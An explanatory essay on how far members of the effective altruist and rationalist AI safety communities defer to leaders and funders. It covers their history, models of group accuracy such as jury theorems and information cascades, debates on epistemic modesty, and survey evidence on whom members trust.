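# Deference to Leaders and Funders in the Effective Altruist and Rationalist AI Safety Communities

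## Who are these communities, and what does it mean to defer within them?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then try to act on the answer. The rationalist community is a looser group, centred on the web forum LessWrong, whose members want to reason better and to hold beliefs no more firmly than the evidence warrants. The two communities supplied many of the first researchers and much of the early money for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm.

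Members have long argued about how much they rely on the judgement of a few leaders and funders. They call this deference, which means believing or doing something because a trusted person or group thinks it is right, without judging the reasons oneself. Everyone defers to doctors and mechanics, but criticism for deferring is uncomfortable for these communities because both set out to replace received opinion with reasoning that people can check.

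### How the two communities began

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. In 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson began writing Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how human judgement goes wrong, and in 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong as a separate site. In his essays there, the Sequences, he taught readers to treat beliefs as probabilities and to revise them by Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability.

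*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) traces the movement to at least four groups that converged between 2008 and 2012: the Singularity Institute with LessWrong, the charity evaluator GiveWell with its donors, a utilitarian forum named Felicifia, and a circle of philosophers in Oxford. The Oxford circle included William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who launched Giving What We Can with Bernadette Young in November 2009. In its first year, 64 people joined and together pledged $21 million, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation named after the time an average person spends at work over a lifetime (Quillette, *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, 2023). Seventeen members then voted on a name for a charity to house both projects and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism".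 The name stuck, though the founders had not meant it for public use.

The two communities partly overlap. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 per cent had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 (about 22 per cent) called themselves effective altruists.

The two communities came to fear AI for different reasons. Yudkowsky's circle worried about how a system far better than people at planning and invention would behave. It would pursue whatever goals its makers managed to give it, and nobody knows how to guarantee that those goals include human welfare. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so such a system might push humanity aside without anyone having intended it. Effective altruists were concerned about the number of people at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2003 that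 the future could hold an astronomical number of happy lives. If so, even a slightly lower chance of extinction is worth more than almost any good one can do in the present. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined this argument with the worry about AI's goals.

The movement's priorities changed gradually. In the 2014 survey, according to the EA Forum history, 71 per cent of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54 per cent supported at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects). By 2022, about a third of the movement's funding went to the long-term future and existential risk. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, although global health and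 development has received much more money for many years.

### The people and organisations

The same few people come up in nearly every dispute about deference. Holden Karnofsky left a finance job in 2007 to found GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld. In 2011, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, came to GiveWell for advice on giving away their fortune. The collaboration grew into Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led for years and which was long the largest funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its *Our History* puts the total it had directed to all causes by mid-2025 at over $4 billion.

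Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another long-standing donor to AI safety. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was the movement's most celebrated new donor until FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. At the time of the collapse, the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and other projects were legally part of two charities under the name Effective Ventures.

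Two researchers link the communities to the AI companies. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and later founded a safety research group. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic, where he is chief executive. eNCA describes him as a key figure in effective altruism's early days who now distances himself from it. It also reports that Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. The same people are often connected by friendship, money and employment, so an outsider who sees two of them acting alike can rarely tell which of these ties is responsible.

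### Authority, deference and persuasion

In 2023, when the movement was arguing about how centralised it was, MacAskill distinguished three reasons why a person might do what someone else thinks they should do.

- **Authority.** You comply because the other person has power over you, and could and would make refusal costly. A manager at an AI company moves an engineer from safety research to a product launch, and she goes because she would otherwise lose her job.
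- **Deference.** You comply because you trust the other person's judgement, and you may not know their reasons. The engineer took the job in the first place because a careers adviser she admires thinks that safety-minded people do more good inside AI companies. Asked to defend that claim against a critic, she could not.
- **Persuasion.** The other person gives you reasons and the reasons convince you. The adviser explains that staff inside a company can influence how it tests a model before release. The engineer looks for holes in this, talks to somebody who resigned from such a job, and decides that the argument holds.

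Someone who saw only that the engineer changed employers could not tell whether she had deferred to the adviser or been persuaded. Many real cases mix the two. For example, she might have leaned towards the job anyway and let the adviser's opinion settle a close call. MacAskill thought that authority was rare in effective altruism and deference fairly common. He wanted more persuasion, but granted that some division of intellectual labour is unavoidable.

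### Dependence and agreement

Two other things produce the same outward behaviour. One is dependence on somebody's money or access. For example, the director of a small institute who gets most of her budget from one grantmaker might say nothing in public against an AI company that the grantmaker's staff admire, though she may privately think the company reckless. She is protecting her funding, not adopting anyone's belief. MacAskill's category of authority doesn't quite cover her, because nobody needs to have given her an order. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to test its models before release is in much the same position. Self-interest is a related motive, since an employee with shares in an AI company has a reason to think well of it that doesn't depend on trusting a leader.

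The other is independent agreement. People who read the same books and find the same arguments convincing will reach the same conclusions, and from outside they will seem to be following one another. Hiring strengthens the effect. Joey Savoie, who has founded charities within the movement, pointed out in the discussion under his essay *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) that research institutes recruit people who already hold particular views, so the hours their staff have spent on a question are weaker evidence than they seem. Another commenter there imagined a MIRI researcher who writes original, well-argued papers but gets four-fifths of his outside input from colleagues, and called this a problem with deference. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that filter bubbles are a real problem but that nothing in the example was deference, and that in his experience people at MIRI defer less than almost anyone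 in effective altruism. I think Kokotajlo is right that the example isn't deference on the definition above, because the imagined researcher judged the reasons himself, even though he met too narrow a range of them.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A second large funder would let the institute's director speak freely but wouldn't help the engineer who took her adviser's word.

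Deference shaped a decision only if a trusted party made an identifiable judgement, others acted on it without checking it, and they would have acted otherwise without it. For example, if a respected funder backs an AI company and a dozen safety researchers then apply for jobs there, the funder's published reasons can establish whether it made a judgement. It is harder to establish whether the applicants checked that judgement, but letters, forum posts and later recollections help. If they examined the reasons and found them good, they were persuaded and did not defer. Nor did they defer if they thought the funder was wrong but applied to stay in its favour, because they were then influenced by its money.

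Critics most often skip the last question. AI companies offer high pay and interesting problems, and some of the dozen would have applied whatever the funder thought. A rough check is to compare the dozen with similar researchers who had the same information but no tie to the funder. If both groups applied at the same rate, deference explains little about why the dozen applied.

### Where the habit came from

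The usual account of why effective altruists defer begins with GiveWell, a case in which deferring was sensible. GiveWell's *Our Story* describes how eight friends in finance tried to choose charities in their spare time and found that it "isn't a part-time job". Charities published little about whether their programmes worked, and the private foundations they asked for help refused to share what they knew. Karnofsky and Hassenfeld raised $300,000 from former colleagues and began working on the question full time. A donor with a few free evenings a year could hardly do better than to use their answer. More than 150,000 people have done so, and GiveWell estimates that they have given over $2.6 billion.

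GiveWell also made this reliance fairly safe. It recommended programmes with a simple case behind them, such as insecticide-treated nets against malaria, and published its full analysis. GiveWell (2017) explained that donors could spot-check any part of the reasoning, and that those with no time could expect somebody else to catch a serious mistake.

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell but worked differently. In a passage that GiveWell quoted in the same post, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy generally aimed to support projects "based on the excitement of trusted people" with exceptional knowledge of a field. He wanted ideas whose merits take unusual thought and knowledge to appreciate, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. He acknowledged this, and also that finding the right people to trust took a lot of work.

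In his 2017 polemic *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, the blogger Ben Hoffman argued that GiveWell had earned trust through careful evaluation and then used that trust to move into areas "where less was checkable". By his account, the movement's pitch had drifted from showing people good charities to telling them to "trust the people we trust". His example was EA Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism had just launched so that donors could hand their decisions to experts. Its four funds covered global health, animal welfare, the long-term future and the movement itself, and every manager worked at GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. The Centre said it respected those organisations' evaluations most and did not intend to rely on their staff permanently.

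Hoffman thought GiveWell's original credibility was less well founded than people supposed. GiveWell had once estimated that VillageReach, a charity working on vaccine logistics in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000, and its recommendation brought the charity over $2 million. GiveWell later found reasons to doubt the pilot results, and Hoffman complained that its public page on the charity did not make this plain. As he said, GiveWell's forecasts went largely untested against final outcomes, but it had made a numerical estimate and had data it could reanalyse and find wanting.

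People working on AI strategy seldom get clear feedback. Whether it helps to fund a safety-minded AI company, or to send it talented staff, depends on how competitors respond and on what a technology that does not yet exist will be like. There is no controlled trial, and the results may take decades or arrive too late to use. It is also less clear who the experts are, because there is so little feedback to test their judgment against. One commenter on Savoie's essay doubted that specialists have much of an edge over bright, quantitative students on moral philosophy or predictions about the distant future. Stefan Schubert, in the same discussion, thought that people who had spent far longer on such questions were usually more likely to be right.

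Savoie traced the culture of deference back to GiveWell. He thinks a newcomer who has read one book and gives a tenth of his income to GiveWell's charities has chosen well. But he sees a real loss when a woman with years in the movement, who knows of some unusual opportunities that most effective altruists have not heard of, splits her donation between the EA Funds because she expects the full-time grantmakers to have more information and better judgement. He adds that deference suits questions of fact better than questions of value. GiveWell is a good guide to saving lives cheaply, but a weaker one to how many dollars of extra income are worth a life. In decisions about AI, the two kinds of question are closely mixed.

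This history is plausible, though nobody has measured how much of the habit it explains, and it fits people who arrived through GiveWell better than those who arrived through LessWrong. *EA Survey 2022* found that fewer people were first hearing of effective altruism through either GiveWell or LessWrong, while 58 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved. So for many recruits, the first expert advice they took from the movement was about their career, and such advice is harder to check than a recommendation to fund bed nets.

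## When does deferring make a group more accurate, and when does it spread one mistake?

A person who defers to someone better informed will usually be right more often. The effect on a group is less obvious, because each person who defers stops contributing their own judgement, and the group loses a chance to catch the expert's mistakes. A few simple mathematical models show how large each effect can be.

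### Independent judges and copied ones

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every judge has the same chance of being right, better than a half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those conditions, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward certainty as the group grows.

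Suppose five people must judge whether a new AI company will keep its safety promises, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 34.6 per cent, exactly four 25.9 per cent and all five 7.8 per cent, so the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, because the share of correct votes is almost always close enough to 60 per cent to be above half.

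Now suppose that everyone copies one member. The group is then right 60 per cent of the time, whether it has five members or 101, because it contains only one independent judgement. Its unanimity gives an outsider no more evidence than that one member's opinion would.

Copying can still be the better policy if the leader is good enough. A leader who is right 80 per cent of the time is more accurate than a majority vote of five independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Matching her takes 17 such judges. So a small group with one expert should probably follow her, while a group of 101 such judges would do better to vote.

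The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 32 per cent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that further. People working on AI strategy get so little feedback that nobody can easily show they are right more than half the time, which is as much a problem for trusting the leader as for trusting the crowd.

### Advisers who make the same mistakes

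Judges can fail to be independent without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that a secret ballot is enough to make votes independent. People who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods, and if these are misleading, they will make the same mistakes. Two researchers who have never met might both repeat an error from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and an observer who treats their views as independent evidence will be overconfident.

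Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. The usual formula comes from asking how much error is left after averaging. Let n advisers each estimate some quantity, let v be the variance of each one's error (a measure of how widely it scatters), and let r be the correlation between any two advisers' errors. The variance of their average is v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. If the advisers were independent it would be v/n. Setting the first expression equal to the variance for some number m of independent advisers, v/m, gives

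m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 advisers and a correlation of 0.2, m is 100/20.8, or about five. A million advisers with the same correlation would still be equivalent to only about five independent ones, because m cannot exceed 1/r. The twentieth adviser from the same circle therefore adds almost nothing, while an equally good adviser whose errors are independent of theirs adds about a fifth as much as all 100 together.

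The formula applies to averaged estimates, and yes-or-no votes don't have to follow it. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which all the voters copy one common answer on some questions and judge independently on the rest. If they copy on a fifth of questions, the correlation between any two votes is 0.2. But if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a very large group would still be right about 92 per cent of the time, because it gets nearly every question right when its members judge independently.

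A group loses much more accuracy when a common influence tilts every voter a little on every question. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models this kind of sharing. If the same judges, each right 60 per cent of the time, have a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden leanings behind their votes, the majority is wrong about 29 per cent of the time, even in an infinitely large committee.

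A single correlation figure isn't enough to predict how accurate a majority will be, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes in its review of the field. According to a result in *Odds Law* (2026), the accuracy of a very large group depends on how often the shared influence makes the typical member more likely to be wrong than right. Extra votes can't help on those questions. A community whose members share a blind spot about, say, the good faith of AI companies might therefore be very accurate on most questions but reliably wrong on that one.

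### How a few early choices can settle everyone else's

People usually take jobs and make donations one after another, and can see what others did before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can lead to an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information.

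Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to join a new AI company. At the outset, joining is equally likely to be a good idea or a bad one. Each researcher has a private hunch that is right 60 per cent of the time. They can see what earlier researchers chose but not why, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

Ana goes first. She has nothing but her hunch, so she follows it.

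Ben can work out Ana's hunch from her choice. If she joined and his own hunch is favourable, he joins too. If his hunch is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he flips the coin.

Chloe sees that both of them joined. Ana's hunch must have been favourable, and Ben's probably was, since a favourable hunch would have made him join for certain and an unfavourable one only half the time. Even if Chloe's own hunch is unfavourable, the balance of evidence gives a 53 per cent chance that joining is right. She joins. (If Ana and Ben had chosen differently, their hunches would have cancelled, and Chloe would be in the position Ana started in.)

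Dev sees three people join. But he knows Chloe would have joined whatever her hunch was, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. He joins, and so does everyone after him.

Suppose that joining is a bad idea. Ana has a 40 per cent chance of joining. If she joins, Ben has a 70 per cent chance of joining too, because he joins if his hunch is mistaken (40 per cent) and flips a coin if it is correct (60 per cent). The first two researchers therefore have a 28 per cent chance of starting a wrong cascade. By the same reasoning, they have a 48 per cent chance of starting a correct one. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases, the process begins again with the next pair. About 37 per cent of cascades (28/76) are wrong. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is below 0.1 per cent.

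The size of the group makes no difference to this. A thousand researchers could easily settle the question by pooling their hunches, but they typically use only the first two or four. They end up right 63 per cent of the time, slightly less often than three independent people taking a vote. This happens even when nobody is lazy or craves approval. Each researcher makes the best choice she can from what she sees, but when she follows the earlier choices regardless of her own hunch, later researchers can't infer that hunch from what she chose.

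In the model, the remedy is to let people see one another's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who also see the private signals behind them. In the second case, a researcher who goes along with the crowd still shares her doubts, and if enough doubts build up, people change their behaviour. Even when people see only choices, cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence, so a modest piece of public news can reverse an apparently solid consensus.

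Effective altruists and rationalists publish many long arguments, so the basic model exaggerates their problem. It fits best where people act publicly but explain their reasons privately, as with many job moves and some grants. Real researchers can also investigate further before they choose. But under the model, they have little reason to do so once the first few people have chosen, since everyone already seems to agree.

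### The case for modesty and the case against it

None of this proves that people should trust their own opinions. Gregory Lewis's essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) is the best-known argument in these communities that they mostly shouldn't. Epistemic modesty is the view that one's own opinion deserves no more weight than the opinion of anyone equally well placed to judge. Philosophers call nearly the same idea the equal weight view.

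Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They look at one and argue until each knows all the other's reasons. Adam still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40 per cent chance. A bystander who knows nothing about trees would have no reason to favour either and should say 60. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also say 60, because the evidence is the same whether one is Adam or Beatrice. Adam can see the shape of the leaves, but his 80 per cent already takes them into account, so he would count them twice if he gave his own figure extra weight because of them.

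Lewis's argument implies that equals should average their views, and averaging ten people's unbiased and independent guesses makes the typical error about three times smaller. When others know more, it implies something closer to full deference. If you own a sundial and somebody else has an atomic clock, you should go by the clock rather than average the two readings. Lewis also reasonably asks people who want to dismiss a body of experts as biased why they themselves would be any less so.

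He thought that both communities were too quick to overrule outside experts and far too deferential to a small set of their own thought leaders, so he did not mean that effective altruists should defer more to those leaders. By the arithmetic above, this is about the worst combination, because it discards the sources whose errors are least like one's own and keeps the ones whose errors are most alike.

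Yudkowsky disagreed. He accepts the mathematician Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who each know the other's conclusion, cannot go on disagreeing. But such people agree because each follows the evidence, including the other's belief, and not because they are trying to agree. A person who averages her view with other people's for the sake of modesty discards information, including what she knows about how carefully she reasoned compared with them.

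He argued that modesty has two absurd consequences. First, most people believe in God, so a thoroughly modest atheist should move a long way towards belief. If the atheist refuses, or says that only certain experts count, he is using his own judgement about when to defer, which modesty was supposed to rule out. Second, dreamers usually think they are awake, so if you may reason only from your membership in the class of people who think they are awake, you should put the chance that you are asleep right now at about a third.

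Instead of modesty, Yudkowsky recommends deferring to people who have earned it. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs for local groups to teach, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a session with volunteers and see what happened. The lesson failed, and Salamon had disagreed even though she understood his reasons. He concluded that she was at least as good as he was at telling which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became slow to overrule her. He adds that no general rule would have picked her out, since he had the more impressive record as a teacher at the time.

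One reader replied that forecasting tournaments seem to support modesty, because a careful average of many forecasts beats almost every individual forecaster. This is good evidence for averaging on short-term questions where forecasts are scored, but weaker evidence for doing so on questions of AI strategy, where nobody has a score.

The equal weight view also has an internal problem. Many able philosophers reject it, so someone who holds it should apparently give those philosophers' opinion equal weight and stop being confident in the view. Brian Weatherson argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that defenders of the view can't reply that these philosophers aren't experts on disagreement, because they have already ruled out treating people as less expert merely for disagreeing. Lewis responds by being modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant.

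### Why 80 and 60 can make 86

A more practical objection came up in the discussion under Savoie's essay on deference. Suppose two people start at 50 per cent on some claim, which is odds of 1 to 1. One finds evidence that takes her to 80 per cent, and the other finds separate evidence that takes him to 60. Her evidence multiplied the odds by four, giving 4 to 1, and his multiplied them by one and a half, giving 3 to 2. Anyone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds by six, which gives about 86 per cent, whereas averaging the two estimates gives 70. She should therefore become more confident after hearing from him, even though he is less confident than she is.

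Emrik, the commenter who raised this, gave a more striking example. Both people start at odds of 1 to 6 on the claim. Her evidence moves her to 2 to 1 in favour, while his moves him only to 1 to 2, so he still thinks the claim is probably false. But his evidence has tripled his odds, so she should triple hers, to 6 to 1. Giving their two opinions equal weight would have lowered her odds instead.

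Lewis concedes in a note that simple averaging isn't quite the right rule, and the two examples don't really conflict. Adam and Beatrice read the same evidence differently, while Emrik's pair have different evidence and, by assumption, read it equally well. So before deferring to someone, it helps to ask whether they have evidence you haven't seen. Two people who formed their views of an AI company from the same ten essays are more like Adam and Beatrice. An engineer who worked there and a policy researcher who studied its lobbying are more like Emrik's pair, and would lose a good deal of accuracy by averaging their views.

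### Counting the same opinion twice

The sum above works only because each person reports the estimate they reached from their own evidence. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's 80 per cent, moves from 40 to 60, and then tells people only "60". Charlie, whose own estimate is also 40, averages Adam's 80, Beatrice's 60 and his own 40, and gets 60. The average of their three independent estimates is 53. Charlie has counted Adam's estimate one and a half times and Beatrice's original estimate only half a time, and he has no way to tell.

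Lewis proposes that people keep two estimates. An independent impression is what a person would believe based only on her own evidence and reasoning, while an all-things-considered view also takes into account what others think. Beatrice should tell Charlie that her independent impression is a 40 per cent chance that the tree is an oak, and that she raised this to 60 per cent after hearing Adam. She can then act on the better estimate without passing Adam's opinion along as if it were hers.

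Mixing up the two does more harm as the chain gets longer. A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow one at a time, with each person announcing a blend of their own observation and the average guess so far. The more weight people gave to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The commenter had not published the simulations, but a simple calculation shows the same effect. If everyone gives nine-tenths of the weight to the running average, about half of the first person's error remains in that average after a thousand guesses, compared with a thousandth if everyone reports only their own observation.

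Similarly, a grantmaker might ask ten researchers about an AI company. If all ten trust the same senior figure and report their all-things-considered views, she may think she has ten independent opinions when she has little more than one. If she then funds the company, other people will take her grant as another independent opinion.

Keeping two figures takes some discipline, and Emrik doubted that people can keep them separate for long. He suggested that how much someone should defer depends partly on their role. Someone allocating money needs the most accurate belief she can get, so she should defer freely, but others should be wary of deferring to her. Someone looking for new ideas does more good by searching where others haven't, even if she is usually wrong. Someone whose forecasts other people rely on has to take particular care not to present someone else's opinion as her own.

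### Thinking one thing and doing another

A person can also keep her own opinion and defer only in her actions. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own unorthodox theory in his research but says that if he were a dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy.

The main argument for deferring in one's actions comes from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It covers cases where any one of several well-meaning people can do something that affects everybody. In one example, a team of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The unilateralist's curse is that the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, so harmful actions happen too often even though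 nobody is selfish or biased.

If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five people who each err 10 per cent of the time, that chance is about 41 per cent, and with twenty it is 88 per cent. If the five acted only on a majority vote, they would make the mistake less than 1 per cent of the time. Condorcet's theorem reflects how the average opinion gets closer to the truth as a group grows, while the curse arises because the most extreme opinion moves further from it.

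Bostrom and colleagues offer several ways out. The group can share its evidence, although people often still disagree afterwards. Each person can also raise the bar for acting alone, by asking what would probably be true if she were the only one in favour. Or the members can follow a rule such as a majority vote while continuing to think what they like ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even a rule that the tallest person decides would cut the risk in the example from 41 per cent to 10. A group can therefore escape the curse by obeying a leader with no special wisdom, although it would still be ten times as likely to go wrong as a group that voted.

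The calculation assumes that the members want the same thing and disagree only about whether the action would achieve it, that any one of them can act with the same result, and that their errors are independent. If all five got their opinion from one person, the chance of a mistaken action would be 10 per cent instead of 41, but a vote could no longer reduce it. The same mathematics applies when any one member can veto a project. The most pessimistic member then decides, and too few good projects go ahead.

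Conformity is harder to defend on historical evidence. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a rule of conformity might not have served humanity well in the past, and they mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the historical objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so heavily that the curse may have been a useful counterweight. If so, whether to conform depends on how strongly a group already discourages dissent, which the formula doesn't take into account.

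Averaging everyone's opinions can also lead a group to undervalue unusual plans. A commenter on *Ingroup Deference* imagines that you think your new plan has a 90 per cent chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10 per cent chance of earning $100. If you trust the experts as much as yourself and average the chances and the payoffs separately, you get a 50 per cent chance of $550, which is worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 if you are right and $10 if they are, so giving each view equal weight makes it worth $455. Unusual plans tend to be worth most when the consensus about them is wrong, and people who defer carelessly can overlook this.

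The unilateralist's curse also applies to fewer decisions than people sometimes suppose. It applies to starting a company that sets off a race to build more powerful AI, because one optimistic group can do that on everyone's behalf. It mostly doesn't apply to one engineer's decision to accept or refuse a job there, because other engineers can still choose differently. Worry about acting unilaterally has also made some people reluctant to criticise AI companies in public. But as another commenter under Savoie's essay observed, the argument against acting alone doesn't extend to investigating alone, and the quality of a vote depends on the separate judgements that go into it.

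## How much do people in these communities defer, and to whom?

Nobody has measured deference in these communities well. The evidence consists of a few small surveys, figures on who provides the funding, and what members report about themselves and each other.

### The argument over Savoie's essay

Joey Savoie wrote in June 2022 that he often met people deeply involved in effective altruism who deferred on major questions, such as which cause to work on or what career to follow, without having investigated them. By investigating, he meant reading the original arguments and the best criticisms of them. He would not count asking a local group leader whether GiveWell is the best charity evaluator, because that is just deferring to someone else.

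Kokotajlo had spent time among graduate students, law students and members of City Year, an American youth service programme, and suspected that effective altruists defer no more than those groups but admit it more often. In his view, effective altruists expect one another to justify their decisions, so they mention whom they are relying on. Elsewhere, people just say what they think, and may not know why they think it. A commenter called Judith replied that effective altruists still defer a great deal by the standards they claim to follow. That is the fairer comparison for a movement founded on checking the evidence. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that more members should defer less. He had found their deference especially frustrating on AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach or pass human abilities).

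Schubert thought that many effective altruists defer too little. People naturally give their own beliefs too much weight, and he doubted that the movement had corrected for this enough, although he thought staff at its largest organisations came closer than most. Asked for examples, he described members who pursue projects he considers much less effective than the usual priorities, and forum critics who attack long-standing practices without wondering whether someone has already considered their objection. He conceded that these examples would persuade only readers who shared his priorities. Someone who thinks the consensus is wrong will wish the same people had deferred less. Much of the dispute about how far members should defer is therefore about whether the consensus is right, and better data on deference wouldn't resolve that.

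In reply, Savoie argued that people who ignore advice sometimes achieve far more than those who follow it. Experienced people had recommended against both FTX and Charity Entrepreneurship, the organisation he co-founded to start new charities. He thought both had turned out to be enormously valuable. FTX collapsed five months later. His general point could still be right, since anyone who backs unconventional projects should expect some to fail, but the example shows that early success can be misleading evidence that the advice was wrong.

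Matthew Dahlhausen, who works on climate change, objected that Giving What We Can presented its recommended funds as if they were about equally good within their fields, even though GiveWell had about five times as many staff as Animal Charity Evaluators and more than ten times as many as the EA Infrastructure Fund. A donor who trusts GiveWell may then place the same trust in a fund with a small fraction of its research capacity.

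### What members report

The most direct figures come from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences and online forum. *What do staff at CEA believe* reports an anonymous survey at a staff retreat, which 31 of about 40 employees answered. Nineteen were trying, at least in part, to work out for themselves which causes matter most, though only four of them were trying to form much of their view on their own. Ten had done some of this work in the past but now mostly relied on intuition or deferred. The other two simply deferred to CEA or its stakeholders.

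The staff were less sure of themselves on AI. Twenty-three thought that reducing existential risk from AI should be a top priority for the movement or the Centre. But 17 wanted to learn more to form their own views or defer less, and nine said they were mostly deferring to others who seemed to think it important. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups overlap. Twenty-one reported a fair amount of pressure to seem better informed about effective altruist ideas than they felt. That pressure probably leads people to understate their deference, even in an anonymous survey. The employee who ran the survey wrote the questions quickly to start conversations, and warned that the results were rough.

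Their job is to promote effective altruism, so they should know its arguments unusually well. A good number of them still took the case for AI safety partly on trust, which supports Savoie's claim. They were not necessarily wrong to do so, since someone who organises conferences may reasonably leave AI forecasting to others.

Effective altruists are much less willing to defer to outsiders. In one round of the *EA Survey*, 23 per cent of respondents agreed that the community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, and 46 per cent disagreed. In the 2024 round, respondents who favoured such deference tended to give AI risk a lower priority, according to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2026). This fits Lewis's complaint that members overrule outside experts too readily and trust their own thought leaders too much, though the survey question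 covered only outside experts.

In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42 per cent of respondents had changed their preferred cause since joining the community, mostly towards protecting the long-term future, and more involved groups favoured such causes more strongly. Deference would produce this pattern, but so would persuasion, because involved members read more of the arguments, and selection, if people who don't care much about the distant future drift away. A survey could begin to separate these explanations by asking respondents for the best argument against their own priority and what would change their minds, but none of these surveys did.

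In its *EA Survey 2020*, Rethink Priorities asked members what had most affected their ability to do good, and personal contact was among the most common answers. Open Philanthropy asked a similar question in 2020 of people it had selected because it expected them to do a lot of good, most of whom worked on the long-term future or were interested in doing so. Each could name up to four factors. Of the 867 answers, between 45 and 50 per cent concerned effective altruism or neighbouring communities. Others concerned things like a supportive family or an altruistic temperament.

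Open Philanthropy also listed 34 organisations, publications and meeting places and asked respondents how much each had helped or hindered them. None received more than 10 per cent of the total credit, so no single institution seems to have been the dominant influence. But an organisation can influence people by giving them good reasons, which is different from deference. The answers may also be biased, because Open Philanthropy funded many of the listed organisations and could see who had written each answer. It advised readers mostly to ignore its own high ranking.

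Members can also misjudge the consensus they might defer to. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found that highly engaged effective altruists expected the community to favour long-term causes more strongly than its members reported doing. Someone who adopts a priority because they believe most members share it may therefore be deferring to a view that most members don't hold.

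### Whose AI timelines people trust

Sam Clarke ran the only survey that asked people in these communities to name whom they defer to. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), he complained that people gave estimates such as "median 2040" without explaining where the number came from, although most of them had no time to form their own view. At Kokotajlo's suggestion, he attached a short survey open to anyone. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong named the three people they deferred to most, in order.

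Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported that respondents gave two answers at least twice as often as any other: their own independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long and widely read forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named at least twice as often as anyone further down the list. Giving first, second and third choices three, two and one points changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

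Respondents were using fewer separate opinions than there were names. Clarke thought some of these people relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so he grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's forecast into an "Open Philanthropy cluster", and Yudkowsky and MIRI into another. He also suspected that some of the less popular authorities were themselves deferring to someone in these clusters.

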